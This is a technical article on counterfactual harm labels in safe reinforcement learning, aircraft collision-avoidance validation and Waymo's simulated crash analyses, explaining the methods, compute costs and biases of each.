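When an agent trains in a simulator, the designer can record every random number the program draws, and so doesn't have to infer the hidden disturbance. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) used this in *Do No Harm* to train a simulated rover and a simulated tractor-trailer under a constraint on counterfactual harm. To their knowledge, they were the first to apply such a constraint in reinforcement learning.

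### Collisions that nobody could prevent

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent maximizes its reward while keeping some measure of danger within a limit. Let g(s) be positive when state s breaks the limit, for example because a vehicle overlaps an obstacle, and zero or negative when the state is safe. A common way to enforce the limit is to subtract w times the violation from the reward and raise the weight w, called a Lagrange multiplier, as long as violations continue. The designer then doesn't have to guess the right penalty.

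The method fails when some violations are unavoidable. Suppose a training run starts with a truck two metres from a wall. The truck needs five metres to stop and has no room to steer away. It hits the wall whatever the agent does, so w keeps rising. Vaskov and colleagues warn that w can rise indefinitely and destabilize learning.

Designers usually avoid this by starting every training run in a clearly safe state, such as standing still in the middle of the road. The agent then rarely gets close to the point where a collision becomes inevitable, and may behave dangerously when it does. Some environments have no safe starting state, because an outside force can push the agent past that point from anywhere.

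### The harm constraint

Vaskov and colleagues instead penalize the agent only for violations that a default policy would have avoided or made milder. Under the default policy, both vehicles brake as hard as possible, while the rover steers towards the centre of its corridor and the truck holds its wheels at their current angle.

At each state the agent visits, let G be the worst violation that follows in the actual run, with later violations discounted. Let G′ be the worst violation when the default takes over from the same state with the same noise. The harm at that state is

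H = E[max(0, G − max(0, G′))]

where E is the average over chance events. The inner max means that the agent may pass closer to an obstacle than the default would, as long as it doesn't hit it. The outer max comes from the definition of harm by Richens and colleagues, which Vaskov and colleagues adapted to violations that may take many steps to appear. It keeps runs in which the agent does better than the default from making up for runs in which it does worse. The constraint requires the expected value of the worst harm in a run to be zero.

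An agent can always meet this constraint by copying the default. If the truck brakes fully before hitting the wall, its harm is zero and w stops rising. If it accelerates, the harm is the extra severity of the crash.

Vaskov and colleagues also tested a constraint on the average effect of the agent's policy:

E[G] − max(0, E[G′]) ≤ 0

Suppose a gust of wind is equally likely to come from the left or the right. Braking leads to a collision of severity 2 if the gust comes from the left, and the agent's swerve leads to one of the same severity if it comes from the right. In the other case, under either policy, the vehicle stops just short of the obstacle, where g is 0. Both policies have an average violation of 1, so the swerve satisfies the average-effect constraint. But its harm is 1, because in half the cases it causes a collision of severity 2 that braking would have prevented. This harm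 doesn't show up in the averages, just as the deaths caused by the second treatment didn't in the medical example.

A weaker constraint compares the two policies only on average over all starting states. An agent can satisfy it and still crash where braking would have been safe, if it avoids enough crashes elsewhere.

### Replaying a few steps and estimating the rest

The harm formula covers all later steps, but Vaskov and colleagues simulate only the first N. For each state the agent visited, their algorithm does the following.

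1. It runs the default policy for N steps from that state, using the noise recorded in the actual run.
2. At the last of these states, a learned value function V estimates the worst violation still to come under the default.
3. It works backwards through the replayed states to get an estimate for the first one.

The backward calculation is

Ĝₖ = max{g(sₖ), γ[λĜₖ₊₁ + (1 − λ)V(sₖ₊₁)]}

where sₖ is the state after k steps of the default, γ is the discount factor, and Ĝ at the last step is V. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate relies on the replay. V is a neural network that learns what happens on average under the default, so a low λ gives more weight to average luck and less to the luck of this run. The agent's own worst violation comes from the same kind of calculation, and a standard learning algorithm called PPO then updates the policy.

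### The rover and the truck

The rover had to drive around a U-shaped corridor and stop at a goal. Road friction varied at random between training environments, and the rover received only a noisy reading of it. Half of the agents started in states from which the default could not avoid a violation. Each replay covered 2.5 seconds, with N = 5 steps of half a second each.

The truck had to park a trailer whose wheelbase was random and hidden from the agent. Its violations counted more at higher speeds, to reflect the impact's energy. In this task, N was 4, and 22 percent of agents started where the default could not avoid a collision.

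Vaskov and colleagues trained two policies for each type of constraint, one limiting the size of violations or harm and the other limiting their probability. They tested each trained policy from 20,000 random starts. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent caused a violation or made one worse than it would have been under the default.

| Constraint | Rover, size | Rover, probability | Truck, size | Truck, probability |
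|---|---|---|---|---|
| No violations, training from safe starts only | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| No worse than the default, averaged over all starts | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Average effect at each state | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Harm | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Two methods from earlier papers had harm probabilities of 0.06 and 0.09 for the rover, and 0.18 and 0.20 for the truck. With 20,000 starts, sampling error is well under one percentage point, but a second training run could change the results by more than that. The evidence favoring the harm constraint over the average effect is therefore weak for the rover (0.02 against 0.03) and somewhat stronger for the truck (0.11 against 0.14).

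The version that limits the probability of harm was best for the rover but did poorly for the truck. To have zero harm in an unavoidable collision, the truck must brake at exactly the maximum rate, since anything less makes the impact slightly worse. PPO draws actions from a bell curve and almost never hits that exact value. This version penalizes a tiny shortfall as heavily as a serious one, so the agent learns little from the penalty. The rover's constraint depends on distance instead of impact energy, and steering towards the centre is enough to avoid harm.

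The truck trained on averages over all starts did worst, as its weak constraint would suggest, crashing in 20 percent of the starts from which braking would have been safe. The best harm-trained truck did so in 6 percent and the best harm-trained rover in 1 percent. These two also had the highest goal rates in their experiments, reaching their goals in 93 and 99 percent of runs from starts where the default was safe. The rover trained to limit the probability of a bad average effect had a harm probability of 0.03 but reached its goal in 89 percent.

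The 6 and 1 percent are also how often the plain event label "the agent crashed and the default would not have" is true. By that measure, the harm constraint has no advantage for the truck, because one of the policies trained only from safe starts also crashed in 6 percent of these cases. That policy's collisions were more severe, but a true-or-false label doesn't record severity, so it would have missed most of what the harm constraint achieved.

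Hard braking is also an imperfect default. From some starts, the trained trucks avoided a collision that braking would not have prevented. They did so at a rate of 0.06 to 0.09, depending on the constraint, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for the rover. A truck that crashes from one of these starts counts as harmless if it hits no harder than a braking truck, even though steering could have prevented the crash. Vaskov and colleagues note that a default with evasive steering would reduce this problem.

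### When the noise is not known

In both experiments the simulator supplied the exact noise, so the coupling was known and one replay per state was enough. For a real truck, there is no complete record of the random influences on its tyres.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalize harm without that knowledge. They estimate the average outcome and the spread of outcomes for each action, then assume a correlation ρ between the outcomes that two actions would have for the same person. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, the probability that action a turns out worse than the reference action a′ is

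Φ((r′ − r)/√(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′))

where r and r′ are the average outcomes, σ and σ′ are their standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1. The probability of harm is 1 percent if ρ is 0.9, 24 percent if ρ is 0 and 30 percent if ρ is −0.9. The data cannot determine ρ, so Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis over a plausible range.

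This method takes little compute because it needs no rollouts. But it compares only the immediate outcomes of the two actions, so the penalty for an action leaves out any harm it causes several steps later.

### Counting the simulated steps

To label every step of a run, a program has to simulate a baseline from every step. If the run has T steps, each baseline lasts H steps, and each step needs K samples to cover the possible disturbances, the total is

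T × H × K

A run of 300 steps with a horizon of 100 and 20 samples therefore needs 600,000 simulated steps, or 2,000 for every step of the actual run. A single label for the whole run needs only 6,000 simulated steps if it uses 20 baselines that all start at the beginning and last 300 steps.

The truck's runs also lasted up to 300 steps, but with a horizon of N = 4 and one replay from each state, each run needed at most 1,200 simulated steps. Knowing the noise reduces the number of replays per state from 20 to 1, and the learned value function reduces the horizon from 100 to 4.

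Counterfactual simulation and the additional networks lengthened training by 5 percent for the rover and 25 percent for the truck. The rover's increase is surprisingly small, since the simulator took five replay steps for every ordinary one. Simulating the vehicles' motion must have been a small part of the training work. If the overhead is spread evenly, each replayed step adds about 1 percent for the rover and 6 percent for the truck. At the truck's rate, training would take about 7 times as long with a horizon of 100, and about 126 times as long with 20 samples as well. Vaskov and colleagues acknowledge that the overhead could be significant with a slow simulator and a long horizon.

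### Fast simulators and slow world models

Hand-written simulators can now run thousands of copies of a world at once on a graphics processor (GPU). *JaxNaviSim* (2026) simulates ship movement alone at up to 9.2 million steps per second on one Nvidia H100. With full observations and collision checks, which a harm label needs, the speed is 1.28 million steps per second.

Simulation speed also depends on the physics. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robots, runs at 2.03 million steps per second on one consumer GPU when simulating a pole balancing on a cart, but at 8,860 when simulating a soft body being pushed.

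Large learned world models, which generate video, are far slower. *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026), a model of robot arms, takes 2.3 seconds to generate 25 frames on an H100. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 runs at 24 frames per second, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. The survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) lists models that reach 40 to 50 frames per second, in one case with worse image quality. Decart's driving model with three camera views runs at 22 frames per second, according to the company's *Introducing Oasis 3*. Access to it costs $0.02 per second, according to TechCrunch's *Decart’s new world model can simulate hours of photorealistic driving* (2026).

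The table applies these speeds to the 600,000 steps of the earlier example, counting one frame as one step.

| World model | Steps per second | Time for 600,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ships, hand-written, with collision checks | 1,280,000 | 0.5 seconds |
| Soft body, hand-written | 8,860 | 68 seconds |
| Driving video, learned | 22 | 7.6 hours, costing about $545 |
| Robot-arm video, learned | 11 | 15 hours |

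At 22 frames per second, the 300 labelled steps amount to 14 seconds of driving. Training the truck took about 3.6 billion steps, so its replays, with a horizon of only four, came to 14.4 billion steps. At Decart's price, those replays would cost about $13 million.

Designers who train agents in learned world models therefore limit how much they simulate. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved a robot's policy by returning to earlier points in real attempts and trying other actions in GE-Sim 2.0. For each task, these simulations ran on forty GPUs for about eight hours, or about 320 GPU-hours. The program saved the model's internal state at each point, so a new branch did not have to regenerate the steps before it. It also used more of its compute on decisions where different actions led to different results. Each branch drew fresh noise, so the comparison was interventional.

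Smaller uses of a learned model take less computing time. *WM-R1* (2026), which trains agents to operate phone apps, reports that simulation raised training time by 44 percent, from 7.8 to 11.2 hours. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), one round of training a robot policy inside a learned model took between 7.8 and 28.8 minutes on two GPUs. Vaskov and colleagues used 15,000 rounds, which would take 81 to 300 days at that pace, though the rounds in the two studies are not the same size.

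### What each shortcut risks

A label can be true only if the event occurred in the actual run, so a program that labels finished runs can skip the baseline simulation for runs without the event and introduce no errors. If 1 run in 20 contains a collision, this removes 95 percent of the work.

Parallel simulation is nearly as safe, but it helps with only two of the three factors, because baselines from different steps and with different samples can run side by side, while the steps within a baseline must run in order. The fastest simulators also simplify the physics. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) describes a program that simulates a million cars at 30 steps per second on one GPU and is designed for speed over fidelity. Its designers compensate by randomly varying the physics during training, so that the agent learns to handle many kinds of car. That doesn't help a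 labeller, who needs to know how one particular car would have behaved.

Taking fewer samples makes labels noisier. In one test by Luo and colleagues, a robot had to remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. It succeeded in 69 percent of trials after training on averages over several simulated outcomes, and in 59 percent after training on single outcomes. Each rate comes from 150 trials, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

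Skipping frames can make a learned world model faster. GE-Sim 2.0 can cover four times as much time with the same number of frames, and found no measurable loss of consistency in robot evaluation. Skipping frames is riskier when labeling a brief contact, because the contact may fall between two frames.

Cutting the horizon short is the most serious risk, because a four-step replay misses a harm that would appear at step 50. The learned value function, V, estimates what happens after the replay ends, so the label relies on V's prediction instead of simulation for delayed harm. Suppose braking would have prevented a collision at step 50, but V wrongly predicts an equally bad collision after braking. The computed harm is then zero, and the agent escapes the penalty. If V wrongly predicts that braking would have been safe, the agent is penalized for a collision that braking would not have prevented.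 Even an accurate V gives only the average outcome from the last replayed state, so the part of the label that depends on V no longer describes this particular run.

The two vehicles were easy cases in this respect because a braking vehicle soon stops, and little can happen to it afterwards among fixed obstacles. V therefore had little left to predict. Withholding a drug or leaving a payroll unpaid has consequences that develop over months, so most of the label would come from V.

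Luo and colleagues simulated each branch to its end or to a depth limit rather than train a value function for intermediate states, because such a function might be biased. Their robots succeeded in 58 percent of trials on average, compared with 47 percent for a rival method that used a learned value function with the same world model. The methods also searched differently, so the value function may not explain the whole gap.

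Longer simulation also introduces errors. When Luo and colleagues replayed recorded actions in their world model, the average error per pixel was 1.74 times as large in the last quarter of a rollout as in the first. TechCrunch's reporter drove through Oasis 3, turned back and found that the original intersection had disappeared. The car also passed through other cars, which Decart's chief executive attributed to a shortage of accident data. If a simulated baseline had that fault, braking would never lead to a collision, so every real collision would be labelled as caused by the agent.

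A designer with a reliable simulator can measure the error in V by simulating the full horizon from a random 1 percent of states. With a horizon of 100, this adds an average of one simulated step per real step, which would lengthen training by about 6 percent at the truck's rate.

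## Collisions caused by aircraft collision avoidance systems

Since the 1980s, aviation analysts have simulated dangerous encounters between two aircraft to count the collisions that a cockpit warning system prevents and the ones it causes. The count of collisions caused is a counterfactual event label in official use. Each encounter lasts about a minute, so a simulation can cover all of it and needs no learned estimate of what comes later.

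The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) is compulsory on airliners. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, tracks their distance, bearing and altitude, and estimates the time until each is closest. If that time falls below a threshold of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, and the aircraft are likely to pass too close, TCAS gives the pilots an instruction such as "climb" or "descend", called a resolution advisory. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate their advisories.

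The intended successor, ACAS Xa, issues much the same advisories but looks them up in a large table. Its designers computed the table by maximizing a reward function in a probabilistic model of aircraft and pilots. In March 2022, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, added ACAS X to its rules in *Adoption of Amendment 91 to Annex 10, Volume IV* (2022).

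### Flying each encounter twice

Analysts usually count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. *ACAS safety studies* (Carpenter, 2004), a review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, assumes about one actual collision for every ten of these.

The flight paths come from an encounter model, a statistical model of how aircraft approach each other that analysts fit to radar recordings. A simulator runs each pair of paths twice, once without the collision avoidance system, when both aircraft keep to their paths, and once with it, when the pilots leave their paths if they receive an advisory.

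| Without the system | With the system | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Near collision | Near collision | Unresolved |
| Near collision | Miss | Resolved |
| Miss | Near collision | Induced |
| Miss | Miss | None |

The run with the system serves as the actual run and the run without it as the baseline, so "induced" is a counterfactual event label.

The usual measure of a system's performance is the risk ratio:

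risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

The numerator includes both unresolved and induced near collisions, so two very different systems can have the same ratio. Suppose 1,000 near collisions would occur without any system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 910 | 980 |
| Unresolved | 90 | 20 |
| Induced | 10 | 80 |
| Risk ratio | 10% | 10% |

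System B prevents 70 more near collisions than system A but also causes 70 more. The two treatments with equal recovery rates differed in the same way.

### The limits that ICAO set

In 1989 an ICAO panel proposed separate upper limits on unresolved and induced collisions. According to Carpenter, the panel set the limits aside in 1993 on the grounds that they constrained air traffic management rather than the design of the system. Carpenter adds that TCAS had never met the limits.

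The standards ICAO agreed in 1997 limit only the risk ratio. It must not exceed 0.18 if the other aircraft has no collision avoidance system, 0.32 if it has one but its pilot ignores the advisories, and 0.04 if both pilots respond. A system could therefore pass even if it had caused every remaining near collision.

Induced collisions can make up most of the remaining risk. Carpenter quotes a European study by Arino, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), which found a risk ratio of 0.033 when both aircraft had the system and both pilots responded, of which 0.022 was induced. For all European airspace, including aircraft without the system and pilots who ignored it, the ratio was 0.299, of which 0.045 was induced. The induced share is smaller there because an advisory cannot cause a collision if nobody receives or follows it.

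These ratios depend on how many collisions would occur without the system, which nobody knows. Arino and colleagues assumed 3 per 100 million flight hours, which makes the induced rate 1.35 per billion flight hours. Carpenter argues that the induced rate hardly depends on this assumption, because induced collisions come from encounters that would otherwise have been harmless. The induced ratio, however, would double if the assumed collision rate were half as high.

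### Upgrading TCAS to version 7.1

Version 7.0 of TCAS II had two known faults. It sometimes failed to reverse an advisory, for example from "climb" to "descend", when the situation got worse. Investigators believe this contributed to the collision between two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" also confused pilots, some of whom changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS Safety Study* (2010) put the two problems at 4.7 and 3.8 incidents per million flight hours. Version 7.1 improved the reversals and changed the wording to "level off, level off".

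Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, tested the change at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They built their encounter model from 393,077 encounters in nine months of US radar data. They then simulated 500,000 encounters from the model, oversampling close ones and weighting the results to correct for this. Without TCAS, about 0.3 percent of encounters in the model lead to a near collision. The table shows the results when both aircraft have TCAS, as percentages of the near collisions without it.

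| Pilots | Version | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both respond | 7.0 | 1.30% | 0.31% | 1.61% |
| Both respond | 7.1 | 1.28% | 0.31% | 1.59% |
| One ignores advisories | 7.0 | 5.36% | 4.49% | 9.85% |
| One ignores advisories | 7.1 | 5.34% | 4.27% | 9.61% |

When one pilot ignores the advisories, the upgrade lowers the risk ratio by 0.24 percentage points, 0.22 of which come from fewer induced near collisions. Better reversals ought to help in this case, because if one aircraft descends when the other is supposed to climb, and the other descends too, a timely reversal can separate them.

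When one pilot fails to respond, the induced share rises about fourteenfold. These near collisions are still labeled as caused by TCAS, because only TCAS differs between the two runs. If the baseline were a run with TCAS in which both pilots respond, most of them would be labeled as caused by the pilot.

Espindle and colleagues also used version 7.0 as the baseline for version 7.1. When both pilots respond, the upgrade prevents 11.8 near collisions per billion flight hours and causes 0.67, or one for every 18 it prevents.

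### Why both runs need the same encounter

The two runs must be coupled by starting from the same pair of flight paths. If an analyst instead compared each run of version 7.0 with an unrelated encounter flown without TCAS, only 0.3 percent of those encounters would end in a near collision, so the analyst would label 99.7 percent of the near collisions that remain with TCAS as induced. The true share when both pilots respond is 0.31/1.61, or 19 percent. The risk ratio would still be right, because it depends only on the two overall rates.

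Comparing two versions of the system also requires using the same sensor errors and pilot reactions in both runs. Stroeve (2023), in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, describes an encounter in which one pilot ignored the advisories and small sensor errors decided the outcome. With TCAS II, the encounter ended in a near collision in 13 of 20 runs. If an analyst compared TCAS II with an identical copy and drew the errors separately for each run, there would be a 23 percent chance (0.65 × 0.35) that the first run ended in a near collision and the second did not, which would make the copy appear to have prevented it.

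### When the encounter model is unrepresentative

Espindle and colleagues compared their results with those from two other encounter models. The table gives risk ratios for an aircraft with TCAS meeting one without it.

| Encounter model | Version 7.0 | Version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2008 | 12.46% | 12.29% |
| Europe | 23.1% | 22.1% |
| United States, older | 9.3% | 9.8% |

The upgrade appears to do harm with the older US model. The earlier tests covered only the change to reversals, and the older US test used coarser altitude reports than the European one. The encounters may therefore not explain the whole disagreement.

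The European figures are high partly because fewer aircraft in the European model fly level. TCAS has to predict altitudes, which is harder when the other aircraft starts or stops climbing. In the 2008 US model, version 7.0 had a risk ratio of 10.81 percent against aircraft in level flight, which made up 70 percent of the total, and 16.10 percent against the rest. If only 30 percent flew level, the overall ratio would rise from about 12.4 to 14.5 percent with no change to TCAS.

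Induced near collisions depend especially on how often the model produces narrow misses, since only narrow misses can become induced near collisions. Stroeve simulated both kinds of encounter for TCAS II and a development version of ACAS Xa, with aircraft that turned and changed their rate of climb. The simulated pilots always responded in the standard way.

| Near collisions with the system | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
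|---|---|---|
| Per million encounters that would have been near collisions (unresolved) | 3,930 | 3,430 |
| Per million encounters that would have been narrow misses (induced) | 338 | 485 |

ACAS Xa resolves more near collisions than the other system but also induces more. On these figures, it has fewer near collisions in total only if there are fewer than about 3.4 narrow misses for every would-be near collision. Stroeve did not take the encounters from any real airspace, so the figures don't show which system is safer in service. But they show that a model with too few narrow misses could make the less safe system look safer.

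Encounter models of this kind also contain only two aircraft, so the labels miss any collision with a third. Over Switzerland in 2000, an aircraft climbing fast towards its assigned altitude triggered an advisory in the aircraft above it. That aircraft climbed towards a third, which climbed towards a fourth. The last two passed about 400 feet apart vertically and 2.9 nautical miles apart horizontally. Carpenter considers the outcome a success because the system dealt with each new conflict, but concedes that nobody has properly measured the risk of induced collisions with third aircraft. Espindle and colleagues replayed 28 encounters near Boston with 49 other aircraft in the area and found no new advisories against those aircraft, but the sample was small.

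### Sensor errors

Altimeters can be wrong by more than 100 feet, which is enough to turn a miss into a near collision. Official validation studies have usually simulated each encounter once with exact altitudes, then added a random altimeter error to the final vertical distance between the aircraft. Stroeve instead put the errors into the altitudes the collision avoidance system receives, and simulated each of 50,000 encounters 20 times.

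For encounters with turns or changes in climb rate, the conventional method underestimated near collisions by 5 to 7 percent for TCAS II and 9 to 39 percent for ACAS Xa. The 39 percent figure comes from a set with only 66 near collisions in a million runs. The bias affects comparisons between the systems. In encounters with changes in climb rate but no turns, ACAS Xa had 19 percent fewer near collisions than TCAS II by the conventional method, but 10 percent fewer when the simulation included the errors.

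The conventional method adds altimeter error to the separation after it has been computed with exact sensors, so it misses cases where a small error can change the advisory itself. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* gives an example in which two aircraft with ACAS Xa are descending and only one pilot responds to advisories. With exact sensors, ACAS Xa reverses that pilot's advisory to "climb" and the aircraft pass 1,376 feet apart. If the readings are slightly wrong, it may instead tell the pilot to descend faster, which leads to a near collision.

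Stroeve suggests that ACAS Xa is affected more because its designers adjusted the reward function in simulations that used the conventional method, and so may have fitted the system to the method's errors. No experiment has tested this explanation.

### Pilots

Validation studies usually assume that a pilot either responds five seconds after the first advisory with a fixed acceleration or does not respond at all. Stroeve varied the pilot's response in encounters that included both turns and changes in climb rate. The table shows how many near collisions remain out of every 1,000 that would have occurred without a collision avoidance system.

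| Pilots of both aircraft | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Always respond in the standard way | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Always respond, with varying delay and acceleration | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Ignore 10% of first advisories but usually follow later ones | 7.6 | 9.5 |
| Ignore 10% of first advisories and all later ones in those encounters | 19.5 | 21.1 |

Changing the pilots' behaviour multiplies the number of near collisions by five or six, while the two systems never differ by more than about a quarter. ACAS Xa does better only with standard pilots. In the last row, both pilots ignore their advisories in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of encounters. In these encounters the run with the system is identical to the baseline, and they account for 10 of the roughly 20 near collisions.

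Responding late to an advisory can be worse than ignoring it. In one of Stroeve's simulations with ACAS Xa, two aircraft passed 450 feet apart when one pilot ignored the advisories. When that pilot instead responded slowly, the manoeuvre came just as the advisories reversed, and the aircraft nearly collided.

Real pilots may ignore far more than 10 percent of advisories. Stroeve cites an analysis of 80,955 encounters near large US airports in which, excluding parallel approaches, pilots followed 62 percent of initial "climb" and "descend" advisories. If two such pilots decided independently and never changed their minds, both would ignore the system in 14 percent of encounters. That alone would put the risk ratio at at least 14 percent, compared with the 1.59 percent that Espindle and colleagues found for pilots who always respond.

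The true figure may be lower, because pilots often have a good reason to ignore an advisory. In a survey of 3,800 pilots that Stroeve also cites, the most common reason was that they could see the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. Such pilots might have avoided a collision without TCAS. A baseline in which both aircraft keep to their paths leaves out the pilots' own avoidance, so it can overstate how many collisions TCAS prevents.

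## Self-driving car crashes that happened only in simulation

The result of a simulated road crash depends on how the simulation makes other drivers react, much as the result of a simulated aircraft encounter depends on how it makes the pilots react. Developers and regulators still use such crashes. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has counted collisions that its cars would have had if a test driver had not taken over. *UN Regulation No. 157*, a set of approval rules from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), treats a collision as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful" driver would have avoided it. Waymo's baseline is a prediction of what a particular car would have done, while the regulation's is a standard that a car has to meet.

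### Simulating what would have followed a takeover

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) lists every contact between a Waymo car and anything else in 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona. For all but 65,000 driverless miles, a trained operator sat at the wheel and could take over at any time. The operators sometimes prevented collisions, so counting only real collisions would have made the software look safer than it was.

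The list has 47 contacts, of which 18 are counted as real and 29 as simulated. Two of the 29 also involved real contact after a takeover. Schwall and colleagues counted the simulated version for those two because the simulation predicted a somewhat worse collision without the takeover.

| Expected severity | Occurred | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| Minor injury possible, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
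| Minor injury possible, airbag in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |

Simulated events make up 13 of the 17 contacts that carried a risk of injury, so leaving them out would have omitted most of the dangerous cases.

The comparison runs the other way round from an inaction baseline, in which the agent's activity is what the simulation removes. Here a human intervened in the actual run, and the baseline is the software carrying on. For the 27 collisions that operators prevented entirely, the label is true when the event occurs in the baseline and not in the actual run:

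label = (1 − E(actual run)) × E(baseline)

The event counts against the software even though it never happened. To find such events, Waymo's engineers process each takeover as follows.

1. They start a simulation with the car's recorded position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, and feed the recorded sensor data to the driving software.
2. They let the software drive for a few seconds and note the car's path.
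3. They compare this path with the recorded paths of other road users. If the paths never overlap, they record no contact.
4. If the paths do overlap, they replace the other road user's recorded path with the output of a model of human reactions, and check again.
5. If there is still a contact, they estimate its severity from the object struck and the speed and angle of impact.

The simulations for the 2020 report used the software version that was in the car at the time of each takeover. Engineers had since used those takeovers to improve the software, so a newer version would have had an unfair advantage.

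### Modelling other people's reactions

Schwall and colleagues give an example of why step 4 is needed. A Waymo car slows down for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation, the software stays in control and the Waymo car keeps slowing, but the car behind follows its recorded path at full speed and hits the Waymo car. A real driver would probably have braked.

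Waymo's reaction models simulate a person responding to a surprising event after a delay, then braking or swerving within human limits. Waymo fitted them to data from real collisions and near-collisions, with separate models for heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Each model gives a single response to a given situation, which Schwall and colleagues chose for simplicity and transparency, but real people's responses vary. If 20 percent of drivers would react too slowly to avoid hitting a braking car, a model with a typical reaction time would predict no collisions in 100 such cases, when about 20 would have occurred. Schwall and colleagues suggest that giving each outcome a probability could be an improvement.

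The simulation can also miss collisions, because the reaction model runs only after an overlap and so can remove a contact but not add one. Suppose a cyclist drifts into the car's lane, the operator brakes hard, and the noise makes the cyclist look up and steer away. In the simulation the software does not brake, but the cyclist still steers away because the simulation replays the cyclist's recorded path. The paths never overlap, so the reaction model never runs and the takeover is counted as harmless.

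Engineers sometimes have to guess the state of another driver. Late one night, a car came towards a Waymo car on the wrong side of the road. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react and would have kept to the recorded path. If the driver would instead have swerved at the last moment, this crash, one of the eight most serious events on the list, would not be on it.

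Waymo concedes that these simulations show what could have happened, not what definitely would have. Some simulated collisions might not have occurred, and some takeovers that look harmless might have led to a collision if another driver had been distracted at the wrong moment. The simulations also stop at the first impact, so they leave out any second collision it causes.

The total is sensitive to even a low rate of contacts that the simulation misses. According to Schwall and colleagues, more than 99.9 percent of takeovers led to no simulated contact. If that applies to the 2019 drives, 29 simulated contacts imply more than 29,000 takeovers. If only 1 in 1,000 of the takeovers with no simulated contact would really have ended in one, the true number of contacts would be about twice as high.

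### Driverless miles and fatal crashes

When a car has nobody at the wheel to take over, the software's outcomes can be observed directly, so there is no need to simulate what would have happened without a takeover. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's report on its first million miles without an operator, which lists 20 contacts, all on public roads, and no reported injuries. Favaro and colleagues expect a developer to rely on test drives and simulation before deployment, and more on observed outcomes afterwards. Waymo still uses counterfactual simulation to evaluate new software before releasing it.

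Severe crashes are too rare to show up in a few million miles of driving, so Waymo's researchers simulated how their software would have handled past fatal crashes. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, starts from the fatal collisions in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports and other evidence, without knowing who would use the results. In 72 of them, the researchers could replace at least one driver with Waymo's software. They replaced one driver at a time, for 91 drivers in all.

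| Role of the replaced driver | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made the unexpected move that led to the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Had to respond to that move | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks. The software drove as it normally would, obeying signals and speed limits, so it did not repeat the error, such as running a red light or turning carelessly, that had started each crash. The data also include only fatal crashes, so they can show collisions that the software would prevent but not collisions that it would cause in traffic that people handle safely. Aviation analysts count the second kind separately, as induced collisions. Scanlon and colleagues warn that a single simulation built from police records is uncertain and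 that the software's performance may vary.

### An attentive driver as the baseline

Many drivers in fatal crashes were drunk, and others may have been tired or distracted, so outperforming them is a low standard. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues added a model of a sober driver who is always looking at the danger. They call it NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict", and describe it as a driver "that does not exist in the human population".

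The model driver's reaction time depends on how quickly the evidence of danger builds up. It then brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared (m/s²), and can swerve at the same time. The researchers compared it with Waymo's software in the 16 cases where the software had needed an emergency manoeuvre. The software avoided 12 of the collisions and the model driver 10. Compared with the original crashes, the software cut the risk of serious injury by 93 percent and the model driver cut it by 84 percent. The software did better mainly because it reacted sooner. In three of the model driver's six collisions, it had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

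A difference of two collisions in 16 is small, and Waymo's own researchers wrote the model and ran the simulations. A more important limit is that the model driver takes over only once the emergency has begun, at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen. This isolates the quality of the emergency reaction, as Scanlon and colleagues intended, but leaves out everything the software did earlier. In 20 other cases, the software avoided the crash without any emergency manoeuvre, and the comparison does not count these in the software's favour.

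The same design could hide a fault in the software. If the software approached a blind junction too fast, the model driver would start at that speed and might crash too, so the collision would look unavoidable even for an attentive person. One of the 16 cases shows this effect on a small scale. The original driver had been travelling just below the speed limit. The model driver started at the software's speed, exactly at the limit, and had a slightly more severe crash than the original driver.

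### The simulated driver in UN Regulation 157

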